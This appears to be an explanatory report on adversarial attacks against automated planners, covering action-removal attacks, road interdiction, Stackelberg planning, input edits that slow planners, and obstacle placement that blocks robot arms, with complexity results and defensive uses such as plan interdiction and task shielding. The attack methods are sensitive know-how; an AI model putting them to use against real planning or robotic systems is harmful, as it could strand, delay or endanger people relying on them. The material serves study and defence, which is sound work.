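# Attacks on planners before planning and during execution

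## What a planner does and when an attacker can interfere

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before taking it. A planner receives a description of the current state, the goal and the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. Delivery routing, airport ground control, robot navigation and chemical production scheduling all use planners. Language-model agents that draft a list of steps before calling any tools also plan, in a looser sense.

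An attacker can change the problem before the planner computes a plan, or interfere while an agent carries the plan out. Most planning algorithms are built on the assumption that neither will happen. When Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) wrote *Adversarial Planning*, they knew of few if any earlier attempts to study how an adversary could subvert the planning process itself, as opposed to the sensors and software around it.

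### The planning instance

Vie and colleagues use STRIPS, a standard notation for classical planning problems. A STRIPS problem, or planning instance, consists of an initial state, a goal, and a finite set of actions. The initial state is a list of facts, such as "cargo 1 is at SFO", and the goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

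The sample problem comes from air cargo. Cargo 1 and plane 1 are at San Francisco (SFO), cargo 2 and plane 2 are at New York (JFK), and the goal is to swap the two cargoes. The agent can load, unload and fly, and each action has a cost of 1. To load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO, both must be at SFO; afterwards the cargo is in the plane and no longer at the airport. This is a grounded action because it gives a value to every parameter in the template "load some cargo into some plane at some airport". With two cargoes, two planes and two airports, the load template yields eight grounded actions, the unload template eight and the fly template four, for a total of twenty. Realistic problems often have thousands of grounded actions.

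The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions:

$$\text{plan cost} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} c(S_i, A_{i+1})$$

Here $S_i$ is the state after $i$ actions and $c(S_i, A_{i+1})$ is the cost of taking the next action from there. An optimal plan has the lowest possible total cost. For the cargo swap that total is 6, since each cargo needs one loading and one unloading, and a plane has to fly in each direction. Two planes can carry one cargo each, or one plane can make a round trip.

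Because of that slack, an attacker who deletes only one of the twenty grounded actions can't raise the cost of the best plan above 6. Every action involves only one plane, and the other plane can do the whole job. But if the attacker deletes both "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" and "load cargo 1 into plane 2 at SFO", cargo 1 can never leave San Francisco. No plan then exists, which researchers usually record as an infinite cost.

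### Fixed plans and replanning

A plan depends on predictions about how the agent's actions will change the world. Nau points out in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* that most real environments violate the assumptions behind these predictions. The resulting errors are tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences, but an attacker who causes errors deliberately may make them frequent or severe.

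The damage an error does depends on whether the agent replans. An agent with a fixed plan computes the whole sequence of actions once and then executes it. A replanning agent compares the world with its model during execution and computes a new plan when they differ. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a simple working version, in which a small function checks whether an action had its expected effect, and a failed check triggers a new plan.

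Some surprises don't require a new plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which deals with planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, distinguishes an anomaly, where the observed state differs from the predicted one, from a predicted failure, where some later step can no longer work. A plane that arrives at the wrong gate may be only an anomaly. According to Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), an agent facing a real failure can patch the old plan and keep what still works, compute a new one, or give up the goal and hand the problem to someone else. The choice affects how far a small disturbance spreads. In one older experiment that Tewari cites, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%.

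Vie and colleagues call these two kinds of planner "offline" and "online". Their examples are a Mars rover's navigation, which fixes its route beforehand, and a Tesla's, which updates its route as the car moves. They also use these words for attacks, so this report uses "fixed-plan" and "replanning" for agents and keeps "offline" and "online" for attacks.

### Offline and online attacks

Vie and colleagues define an adversarial change as the removal of one grounded action from the planning instance. An offline attack removes actions before the agent starts planning, so the agent has to find a plan with those that remain. An online attack removes actions while the agent is executing its plan. The same paper tests one removal method in both settings. Removal can also represent an extreme increase in cost. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) notes that giving a road an arbitrarily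 large cost has the same effect as blocking it.

The two definitions settle more than the attacker's timing. In the offline attack the attacker acts early, and the agent also finds out early, because its planner receives the altered instance. In the online attack both things happen late. But the attacker's choice and the agent's discovery are separate events, and there is a further point after which discovery no longer helps. So an attack has three moments worth keeping apart:

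- when the attacker fixes the change;
- when the agent learns of it;
- when the agent can last do something useful about it.

In the Canadian Traveller Problem, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, the agent discovers the attacker's choice only some time after it is made. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the problem in 1991. A traveller has a complete map, but some of its roads are blocked. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) describes each instance as having a visible part, the map, and a hidden part, a set of at most $k$ blocked roads. The traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching one end of the road. This is a hidden blockage, because the road is already blocked before the traveller knows about it. Bar-Noy and Schieber later recast the problem as a game in which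 an adversary can block roads during the journey.

### One map, three attacks

A small map shows what difference this makes. Two-way roads join S to A at cost 1, A to T at cost 1, and S to T at cost 3. An agent at S wants to reach T, and the attacker may remove the road from A to T. The agent always follows the lowest-cost route it knows of, given the blockages it has found so far. Chernyshev and colleagues call this strategy GREEDY, and it is roughly what a driver with a navigation app does.

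| Attack on A–T | Attacker fixes it | Agent learns of it | Route taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | S–A–T | 2 |
| Open removal | before planning | before planning | S–T | 3 |
| Removal during the journey | when the agent reaches A | at A | S–A–S–T | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| Hidden blockage | before planning | at A | S–A–S–T | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |

The open removal and the hidden blockage happen at the same time and cost the agent different amounts. The hidden blockage and the removal during the journey happen at different times and cost it the same. What matters on this map is whether the agent knows about A–T when it commits to the road towards A. (An agent that took the direct road from the outset would pay 3 in every case.)

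The total distance also increases smoothly with the time of discovery. If a radio warning reaches the agent after it has driven a distance $x$ along the road to A, and it can turn round on the spot, it drives $x$ back to S and then takes the direct road, for a total of $3 + 2x$. The total is 3 if the warning comes at the start, 4 if it comes halfway, and 5 if no warning comes before A.

The last chance to respond deserves separate treatment because it can pass before the agent discovers the attack. If the road from S to A were one-way, the agent would still discover the hidden blockage at A, but it could not go back and would never reach T. A warning at S would still keep the cost to 3. A fixed-plan agent gets stuck at A even on two-way roads because it cannot use what it discovers there. Similarly, in the cargo problem, Vie and colleagues observe that stopping an agent from unloading cargo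 it has already loaded is likely to do damage.

A live attacker does have one advantage over any advance blockage, because it can close a road the agent has already crossed. With two removals, it can let the agent drive to A and then close both A–T and the road back, leaving the agent stranded. If the attacker had closed the same two roads before the agent set out, the agent would have seen at S that the road to A was closed and taken the direct road for 3. Timing therefore matters largely, but not only, because it affects what the agent knows when it commits to a route.

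Chernyshev and colleagues measure a traveller's performance by dividing the distance travelled by the distance someone who knew all the blockages would have travelled. For the hidden blockage on this map, the ratio is 5/3. They call the full-knowledge distance the "optimal offline cost", which is another sense of "offline", unrelated to when an attacker acts.

### Real changes and false reports

So far the attacker has actually removed a road, but forging a notice about one is easier. If a forged notice tells the agent that A–T is closed, the agent takes the direct road, at a path cost of 3, just as if A–T were gone. The better route still exists, and an agent that checked the notice could use it, but the agent in the example never checks because the notice keeps it away from A–T. If a forged notice instead tells the agent that a closed road is open, the agent discovers the lie when it arrives.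 By then it has already made the trip, so the result is the same as with a hidden blockage.

Vie and colleagues collect practical examples of both. Cars that exchange messages about hazards can misreport them. The artist Simon Weckert carried 99 phones along an otherwise empty street, and mapping software registered the slow-moving cluster as a traffic jam and routed nearby drivers elsewhere. An intruder who edits a chemical plant's inventory database gives its scheduler false information about stock. By contrast, an attacker who rents space in a data centre and generates heavy computing load actually changes the resources the planner must allocate, so checking the readings would confirm the change.

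*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, makes a similar distinction. It classifies sensor spoofing and jamming as attacks on perception, separate from attacks on planning, but warns that perception errors lead to unsafe plans. The two can look identical to the planner, but they are different problems for the defender because verification can't restore a road that is gone.

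### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who defend image classifiers and similar systems, argues that a security claim without a threat model is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, adds that success rates are not directly comparable across different threat models or aims. For planners, it helps to split what an attacker can do into what they can change and how much, so the threat model has four parts.

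Vie and colleagues let the attacker remove grounded actions. Other attackers might raise an action's cost, falsify the initial state, or tamper with the data a system used to learn its model of the world.

The **budget** limits the number or size of the changes. Vie and colleagues allow at most ten removals, from sets that usually contain thousands of actions. Work on images more often limits size, for example how much any one pixel may change. A result can depend sharply on the budget. In the cargo swap, one removal achieves nothing, but two make the problem unsolvable.

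**Knowledge.** The best-informed online attacker in Vie and colleagues' scheme knows the agent's current state, its goal, its next state, and its search heuristic, the rule of thumb it uses to estimate the distance to the goal. A weaker attacker has to guess the next state from the heuristic. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the planner but may understand the problem well. It knows the goal, along with the agent's current state in an online attack or its initial state in an offline one. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards agency NIST, uses "black-box" similarly, for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the machine-learning system, "white-box" for one with full knowledge, and "gray-box" for the range between.

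An attacker may want the agent to reach its goal less efficiently, fail outright, lose time, or do something the attacker chooses. Vie and colleagues describe the extreme case as an agent that never reaches its goal and does not know that it never will. An attacker can also delay the agent before it moves, since an altered planning instance may take longer to solve. This matters for a vehicle with a small battery.

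An attacker's preferred timing can depend on its aim. On the S–A–T map, an attacker who wants to waste the agent's fuel should hide the blockage, for a gain of 5. If the attacker instead wants the agent to take the direct road, perhaps to intercept it there, closing A–T in full view achieves this immediately, and secrecy adds nothing.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Vie and colleagues call their offline attack "static" and their online attack "adaptive". This follows usage in the study of online algorithms, which must act before they have seen the whole problem. In that field, an adaptive adversary chooses each change after seeing the agent's earlier moves, while an oblivious adversary fixes every change in advance. The name "oblivious" is misleading, because this adversary knows the agent's rules in full and only cannot see its random choices.

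An attacker who must act before the journey starts is hardly worse off against an agent that makes no random choices, because the attacker can work through the agent's journey beforehand and place the blockages where the agent will meet them. This is why the hidden blockage and the removal at A both cost 5. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, Hazła and Volk, 2026) recounts a result by Ben-David and colleagues that a deterministic algorithm has the same worst-case ratio against both adversaries. The result assumes an adversary who decides only parts of the map that the agent has not yet seen, so it does not cover closing a road behind the agent.

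An adaptive adversary can do more harm than an oblivious one when the agent chooses at random. Suppose the map also has a town B, with roads S–B and B–T at cost 1 each, and the attacker can block one road. An agent that always tries A first incurs a total cost of 4 against either adversary, because it goes to A, returns to S, and then goes through B. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between A and B, an oblivious adversary has to guess which way it will go, so the total is 2 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 3. An adaptive adversary waits to see which way the agent went, so it can make the total 4 every time.

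Security researchers use "adaptive" differently. Carlini and colleagues use "adaptive adversary" to mean one who has studied a particular defence and designed an attack to beat it, and they consider tests against any other kind of attack to be of very limited use. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a test of layered defences for language models that look up documents, specifies this sense because other papers in its area use the term loosely. "Defence-aware attack" is a clearer name for this kind of attack.

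The two properties are independent. An attacker might know that a navigation system ignores road closures reported by only one source, and so forge notices from three sources the night before. That attacker is defence-aware and oblivious. An attacker who follows a truck and blocks whichever road it turns towards is adaptive in the theorists' sense, but may know nothing about the truck's defences.

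## Finding the most damaging change before planning starts

An offline attacker has a copy of the planning instance and time to experiment. They can delete an action, run their own planner to see what the agent would do, then put the action back and try another. The cargo swap has only 20 single removals and 190 pairs. A version with ten cargoes, five planes and five airports has 600 grounded actions, which make 179,700 pairs and almost 36 million triples. Each trial means solving a planning problem, so the attacker needs a way to narrow the choice.

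### Minimum cut

Every planning instance describes a network called its state space, in which each point is a possible state of the world and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A plan is a route from the initial state to a goal state. The minimum cut is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no such route. Standard algorithms find it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

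Vie and colleagues considered this method and rejected it for two reasons. First, the cut may exceed the attacker's budget. On the map with roads S–A, A–T and S–T, the minimum cut contains two roads, so it doesn't help an attacker who can close only one, even though closing A–T would raise the agent's cost from 2 to 3. Second, the algorithm is fast relative to the size of the network, but the network grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. The cargo swap has 64 states, because each cargo is in one of four places (two airports and two planes) and each plane is at one of two airports. The version with 600 grounded actions has about 31 trillion states.

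The cut also counts arrows instead of the actions the attacker deletes. A grounded action usually appears in the state space many times, once for each state where the agent could take it. "Load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" accounts for eight arrows in the cargo swap, one for each combination of places for cargo 2 and plane 2. The two deletions that strand cargo 1 (this action and its counterpart for plane 2) therefore remove sixteen arrows. Cutting the four arrows that leave the initial state also makes the problem unsolvable. A minimum-cut algorithm would pick those four arrows over the sixteen, but they belong to four different actions, so the attacker would need twice the budget.

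### Trying every removal

Brute force works better if the attacker starts from the agent's plan. Deleting an action that the plan doesn't use leaves the plan intact at the same cost, so only the actions in the plan are worth deleting. The attacker solves the original instance to get a plan with $p$ actions, then solves it again without each of those actions in turn, for a total of $p + 1$ planner runs. If the planner always returns optimal plans, the attacker is certain to try the most damaging single removal.

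For $k$ removals, Vie and colleagues describe trying combinations of actions from the original plan, which takes on the order of $p^k$ runs. This search can miss the best attack. Suppose the planner solves the cargo swap by sending plane 1 on a round trip. All six actions in that plan involve plane 1, and deleting any combination of them leaves the best cost unchanged. The search never tries the pair of removals that strands cargo 1, because that pair includes an action for plane 2.

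The remedy is to look at the new plan after each removal. *A More Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Finding the Most Vital Edges* (Bazgan, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2018) describes this search for road networks and credits it to Golovach and Thilikos. The search finds a shortest route, tries deleting each link on it, finds the shortest route in what remains, and repeats until it reaches the limit on deletions. It is exact because any set of deletions that lengthens the journey must include at least one link of the current shortest route. In the cargo swap, deleting "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO" leads to a new plan in which plane 2 picks up cargo 1. Deleting plane 2's loading action as well leaves no plan. The search for two removals takes at most 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 planner runs.

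The number of runs still grows very fast. With 50-step plans and three removals, there are 127,551 runs, which take about 89 days at a minute each. Brute force also works only if the attacker's planner can solve the original instance, so the attacker needs a planner about as good as the agent's. Vie and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that reuses damaging patterns from small instances.

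### The most vital arcs

Probably no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case. The evidence comes from interdiction, the study of how to make the shortest remaining route in a network longer by removing or lengthening links. Its basic problem is called "most vital arcs" or "most vital edges". Given a network with a length on each link, a start $s$, a destination $t$ and a budget $k$, the task is to find the $k$ links whose removal makes the shortest route from $s$ to $t$ as long as possible. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether removing some $k$ links makes that route at least $h$ long.

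Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber showed in 1995 that this question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the list of removed links, which a computer can check with an ordinary shortest-route calculation. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these, but may not be in NP.

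Vie and colleagues carry this result over to planning with a reduction, a recipe that turns any most-vital-arcs problem into a problem about removing actions:

- For each point $i$ in the network, create a fact "the agent is at $i$".
- Make "the agent is at $s$" the initial state and "the agent is at $t$" the goal.
- For each link from $i$ to $j$, create an action with the same cost as the link. It requires "the agent is at $i$", deletes that fact, and adds "the agent is at $j$".

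The state space of this planning instance is the original network. Each plan corresponds to a route of equal cost, and removing $k$ actions has the same effect as removing the $k$ matching links. So $k$ action removals can raise the minimum plan cost to at least $h$ exactly when $k$ link removals can do the same for the minimum route cost. Since the instance takes little time to write out, a fast method for choosing the best actions to remove would also solve the most vital arcs problem fast. That problem is NP-hard, so optimal action removal is too.

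The match is exact for one-way links. A two-way road becomes two actions, so the attacker must remove both to close it completely. The one-way problem is still hard. Pan and Schild, whom Bazgan and colleagues cite, proved it NP-hard even on planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat surface with no links crossing.

Finding the single most vital link takes almost linear time, and an attacker can find in polynomial time the fewest links whose removal lengthens the shortest route by 1. Bazgan and colleagues proved that the same problem is NP-hard for an increase of 2, even if every link has length 1. Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most $h$ points in a network so that every link has a chosen endpoint. They build a road map in which each point of that network becomes a road the attacker could close, and each link becomes a short route from $s$ to $t$ that uses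 the roads for its two endpoints. Every other stretch of the map has so many parallel copies that the attacker's budget is too small to close it. The shortest route on this map has length 7. To raise that to 9, the attacker has to close at least one road on each short route, which amounts to choosing an endpoint of every link.

Bazgan and colleagues note that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the attacker lengthens links by inserting extra points into them instead of deleting links.

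NP-hardness gives an agent little protection, because it concerns finding the best possible attack in the worst case, and an attacker may settle for a good one. On a road network, for instance, the attacker can find a shortest route, delete every link on it, and repeat until the remaining routes are long enough. Bazgan and colleagues show that if the target length is $\ell$, this method deletes at most $\ell$ times as many links as necessary.

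### When the attacker has to plan too

So far, each removal has used one unit of the attacker's budget and required no preparation. A real saboteur may have to drive to a bridge before blocking it, or gain access to one computer before reaching the next. *Stackelberg Planning* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that allows for such preparation, in which two players, a leader and a follower, act in the same world. The leader first carries out a sequence of actions. The follower then finds the lowest-cost plan for reaching its goal from the resulting state. The leader's only goal is to raise that cost.

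A Stackelberg planning task is a tuple $\langle V, A^L, A^F, I, G^F \rangle$ of the facts, the leader's actions, the follower's actions, the initial state and the follower's goal. Action removal is the special case in which every follower action $a$ has an extra precondition, "$a$ is enabled", that the leader can delete with an action of cost 1. If the leader's total cost is limited to $k$, it can disable up to $k$ follower actions.

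The model doesn't fix a budget in advance. It compares leader plans by two numbers, what the leader pays and what the follower then has to pay. If closing a road costs the leader 1, the S–A–T map gives these results:

| Roads the leader closes | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| S–T | 1 | 2 |
| A–T | 1 | 3 |
| A–T and S–T | 2 | no route |

Closing only S–T wastes effort because it does no more damage than doing nothing. For each of the other three plans, no alternative is better on effort or damage without being worse on the other. These three plans form the Pareto frontier, from which an attacker can see how much more damage each extra unit of effort would do, and a defender can see how much sabotage the agent can withstand.

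Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, showed that such tasks are PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the problem's description, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure adding an opponent who moves first makes planning no harder.

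This is surprising, but the possible length of plans explains it. With $n$ facts there may be $2^n$ states, and even the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. A computer with modest memory can't store such a plan, but it can step through one and keep only the current state. It can do the same with the leader's plan, then reuse the memory to check whether the follower has any plan left. Ruling out every follower plan may take an enormous amount of time but little memory.

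The opponent does make a difference when plans have to be short, meaning polynomial in the length of the description. Ordinary planning then becomes NP-complete, because a short plan is its own proof: anyone can execute it step by step and see that it reaches the goal. A short leader plan proves much less. To confirm that it works, someone has to establish that every follower plan fails or costs too much. A follower with 20 actions and ten steps has about 10 trillion sequences to rule out. In symbols, the leader's question has the form

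$$\exists\, \pi^L \;\; \forall\, \pi^F : \;\; \pi^F \text{ fails or is too expensive after } \pi^L$$

where $\pi^L$ is a leader plan and $\pi^F$ a follower plan. Problems of the form "there is a short X such that, for every short Y, a quick check succeeds" make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which sits one level above NP. Behnke and Steinmetz proved that Stackelberg planning with short plans is complete for this class. The "for every" is what adds the level. Most vital arcs stays down in NP because a shortest-route algorithm deals with all the follower's routes at once.

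The hardness half of the proof turns a logical formula into a contest. The leader sets some of the variables, then the follower sets the rest and tries to make the formula false. Take the formula "($x$ and $y$) or ($x$ and not $y$)", where the leader controls $x$ and the follower controls $y$. If the leader makes $x$ true, one of the two brackets is true whatever the follower does, so the follower loses. If the leader makes $x$ false, both brackets are false and the follower wins. Deciding whether the leader has a winning choice for formulas of this kind is the standard $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem.

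In practice, an attacker can't always use an ordinary planner to find the most damaging change. Unless NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ are the same class, which few complexity theorists expect, any compact translation of Stackelberg tasks into ordinary planning tasks will sometimes make the plans exponentially longer. A problem can also be easy to plan for but hard to attack optimally. If every action has a single effect and never requires a fact to be false, deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a leader can prevent one is NP-complete.

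The worst case doesn't always arise in practice. Speicher and colleagues search through the states the leader can bring about and call an optimal planner for the follower in each one, using several techniques to skip states that can't improve the result. They tested this on adapted planning-competition problems, including transport problems in which the leader sabotages roads, and found it quite feasible in several domains. Most of the computation goes into repeated calls to the follower's planner, which often solve nearly the same problem. *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing* (2021) reduces both the number of calls and the time they take by carrying information from one to the next.

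### Making the planner slow

An attacker may also try to delay planning rather than change the agent's route. In *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, Vallati and Chrpa (2019) imagine an attacker who can edit the planner's input but must keep its solutions exactly the same, so nobody who inspects the resulting plans will see anything wrong. They use this attacker mainly to study badly engineered models, since a careless modeller can easily introduce the same flaws.

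The simplest edit adds useless objects, such as an extra ball that appears in neither the initial state nor the goal. The planner may spend time creating facts and actions for these objects before discarding them. Vallati and Chrpa added 10% more objects of each type and tested five planners on five domains. The effect was usually small. The worst average slowdown was 57%, and one planner got slightly faster in one domain.

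Adding a useless action did far more damage. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Vallati and Chrpa wrote a faulty version of the "drop" action that takes the ball out of the gripper without putting it in any room. This makes the goal unreachable, so no valid plan can include the action, but a planner may still explore many states beyond it. Vallati and Chrpa merged the faulty drop with a move to another room, which multiplies the number of grounded versions, and listed it first in the file because earlier work suggested that planners favour actions listed early.

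Adding this one action made the planner LPG take 34 times as long on Gripper problems, which had taken it 3.1 seconds on average. That slowdown is measured only on problems LPG solved both with and without the extra action. LPG also solved 35% fewer problems within the 300-second limit, and another planner, Mpc, solved 50% fewer. Most of the other slowdowns were by a factor of 1 to 7. An action that can never apply, because it requires a ball to be in a gripper and in a room at the same time, did little harm in most domains because planners recognised and discarded it. In Gripper they mostly failed to do so, and LPG took 16 times as long.

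An attacker can have a similar effect on robots without touching any files. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, gave an early demonstration on trajectory optimisers, which start with a rough path and improve it step by step. Such a planner looks for the path $x$ that minimises

$$w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a)$$

where $J_d$ penalises jerky or otherwise undesirable motion, $J_c$ penalises coming close to obstacles, $a$ describes where the obstacles are, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_c$ set the balance. Anyone who can move an obstacle can change $a$, and so can reshape the function that the planner is trying to minimise.

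The attacker wants the function to be shaped like a long, narrow valley. The steep sides force the optimiser to take small steps, which make little progress along the gently sloping floor. The condition number measures this as the ratio of the function's largest curvature to its smallest, and Vemprala and Kapoor's attacker tries to make it as large as possible. Computing it requires access to the planner's internals, so their black-box attacker instead looks for the obstacle positions that make the robot swerve most, on the theory that a planner whose output changes sharply is working on a badly shaped problem.

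A small offline test placed a single fixed obstacle in each cell of a grid in turn. Some positions made the optimiser fail, and others made it take many more steps to succeed. The same paper's main experiments belong with online attacks, because they used a second robot that kept moving while the first one replanned. In a cluttered simulated environment, the second robot cut one planner's success rate from 98% to 10%, mostly by causing collisions with other obstacles. When the second robot moved in a random straight line, the first robot reached its goal in 90% of trials.

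### Obstacles that block every motion

A robot arm can usually reach an object in many ways, so blocking one path achieves little. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that tries to block them all with a few 5 cm cubes. The attacker knows the arm's geometry, the scene and the region where the hand must end up, but can't run or query the arm's planner. The cubes' centres must stay at least 10 cm from the arm's starting position and the goal, so the attacker can't simply wall off either one.

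The attack first builds a heatmap of the space around the arm. Tang and colleagues sampled 15,000 collision-free arm positions and gave each a weight. Positions got more weight if the hand could move freely in all directions from them and if the arm was well clear of obstacles, since planners tend to use such positions. They then divided the space into 2 cm cells and added each position's weight to every cell the arm occupied, so the hottest cells are those occupied in many heavily weighted positions.

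The attack then places boxes one at a time. Each goes where it covers the most heat that earlier boxes have missed, within a corridor between the start and the goal and at least 5 cm from the other boxes. Choosing the best set of positions is NP-hard. Without the spacing rule, this greedy choice is guaranteed at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Covering heat is only a stand-in for blocking paths, though, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the attack's success. (Tang and colleagues call the heatmap phase "offline" and the placement phase "online", but both finish before the arm moves.)

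The tests covered three standard motion planners in three simulated tabletop scenes, with 500 runs for each combination of planner, scene and number of boxes. The comparison attacks were random placement and PFA, an earlier attack by Wu and colleagues that repeatedly runs a planner to test where to put obstacles. The table gives the range of success rates across the nine pairs of planner and scene.

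| Attack | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 75–98% | 75–99% | 73–99% |
| PFA | 66–99% | 53–86% | 40–75% |
| Heatmap | 62–83% | 22–65% | 0% |

Five boxes from the heatmap attack stopped every planner in every scene, while random placement needed between 39 and 93. The heatmap took about 21 minutes to build, and each attack then took 1.3 seconds. PFA needed about 20 minutes for every new task. Tang and colleagues expect to build the heatmap once per robot and reuse it indefinitely. That seems optimistic for new scenes, because the weights depend on how close the arm comes to a particular scene's obstacles.

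A "failure" in these tests means the planner found no path within 5 seconds. A planner with more time might have found one. The results are strong evidence that a few boxes can make a task very hard, but weaker evidence that they can make it impossible. The attack also worked on a physical arm, whose planner consistently ran out of time with three or five boxes in place.

The same boxes also caused failures in OpenVLA and π0.5, neural networks that don't plan in this way but turn camera images and instructions directly into arm movements. With three boxes, OpenVLA never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded 14% of the time. They also failed less safely. The conventional planners reported finding no path, but the arms controlled by the networks often slowed down near a box, drifted into it and got stuck.

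### Ruling out plans on purpose

Defenders solve the same problem when the agent is an intruder. In *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, Letchford and Vorobeychik treat a hacker as a planner whose actions are steps such as exploiting a flaw in a particular machine. The defender first blocks some of those steps, and the hacker then computes the best attack from the steps that remain. Vorobeychik and Pritchard later apply this idea in *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) to decide which software vulnerabilities to patch, and find that patching relatively few can significantly reduce a network's exposure.

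*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to flawed procedures. It describes a procedure as a planning instance whose goal is something that should never happen, so any plan that reaches the goal exposes a flaw. In one example, a workflow for approving applications lets a clerk submit an application, escalate it because of concerns about the client, and then approve it directly anyway. Shielding means making the bad state unreachable with the fewest changes to the actions. One change is enough here, such as requiring that the client is safe before direct approval.

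The method can change an action in three ways. It can add a precondition, remove a fact from those the action makes true, or add a fact to those it makes false. These changes can only remove possible plans. Other edits might open a new route to the bad state while closing the old one, a common problem when people repair such flaws by hand.

Pozanco and colleagues compared several ways of finding the changes on 90 small tasks. One method lists the plans that reach the bad state and uses an optimiser to find the smallest set of changes that breaks them all. This works if the list is complete, but listing every plan often used up the computer's memory. The best version stopped at 100 plans and succeeded on 49 tasks. Another method uses a planner to find one plan, tries the changes that would break it, and repeats, much like the exact search for vital links. It solved 42 tasks with the fewest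 possible changes when it tried all single changes first, then all pairs, and so on.

The third method hardly searches. It picks the goal fact that the fewest actions can produce and stops those actions from producing it. This worked on all 90 tasks and was the fastest method, although on the artificial test problems it made 48% more changes than necessary on average. An attacker could use the same shortcut. In the cargo swap, only unloading from plane 1 or plane 2 can put cargo 1 at JFK. The attacker could find these two actions by reading the list of actions, without running a planner, and make the problem unsolvable by deleting both.

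A single change made many of the tasks from standard planning benchmarks unsolvable. This helps a defender who wants to rule out a bad outcome, but an attacker could also have made those tasks unsolvable by deleting one action, since deleting an action restricts the agent at least as much as any of the three permitted changes to it. The artificial problems, which have several independent routes to the goal, needed many more changes, and some needed 11.

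Unlike an attacker, a defender has to worry about keeping the rest of the system working. The definition of shielding requires only the fewest changes that make the bad state unreachable, and doesn't require that good applications can still get approval. Some of the computed repairs were also absurd, such as letting a robot move a block only if some other block was sitting on top of itself. Pozanco and colleagues suggest limiting the permitted changes to prevent this.

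## Blocking an agent as it moves

An offline attacker must commit the whole budget before the agent starts moving, while an attacker who acts during execution can watch where the agent goes and attack only the roads it is about to use. If the attacker waits, the agent also wastes the distance it has already travelled. On the S–A–T map, closing A–T at the last moment therefore did more damage than closing it openly before departure.

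But the online attacker has less time to choose an attack and often less time to carry it out. The exact search for the two worst removals in the cargo swap took up to 43 planner runs, and there may not be time for that many between the agent's steps. A saboteur may manage to close only one road before the agent moves on, or may be too far from the road it needs to close. Each attack the agent sees also gives it a chance to replan. Researchers have separated these effects by studying games with exact rules about who moves when and who sees what.

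### The sabotage game

The simplest of these is the sabotage game, which the logician Johan van Benthem introduced about twenty years ago. A runner starts at one point of a network and tries to reach a goal. She crosses one edge (a link between two points), then a blocker deletes any one edge in the network, and they keep alternating. The runner wins if she reaches the goal and loses if she gets stuck anywhere else. Both players see the whole network, and the blocker has no limit on total deletions.

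In *Strategies in Sabotage Games*, Gierasimczuk and Thoft (2026) proved that the runner wins in a simple graph only if she starts at the goal or one step away from it. A simple graph is a network with at most one edge between any two points.

To see why, suppose she starts anywhere else. On each turn, the blocker deletes the edge between the runner's current position and the goal if there is one, and any other edge if there isn't. Before the runner's first move, no edge joins her to the goal, so that move can't reach it. If she moves to a point with an edge to the goal, the blocker deletes that edge, and because the graph is simple, there isn't a second one. She therefore has no edge to the goal before her next move either, and the same argument applies to every later move. The game must end because each round removes an edge and the network has finitely many. Since the runner can't reach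 the goal, the game ends with her stuck.

A black-box attacker could follow the blocker's rule, since it depends only on where the runner is and where she is going. No planning algorithm helps the runner, because the proof covers every move she could make.

The result is weaker evidence against moving agents than it seems, because an attacker with unlimited deletions could also have isolated the goal before the runner set out. Under its rule, the live blocker needs at most one useful deletion for each edge into the goal, and deleting those edges beforehand would also have worked. A comparison between attackers with the same limited number of deletions is more interesting.

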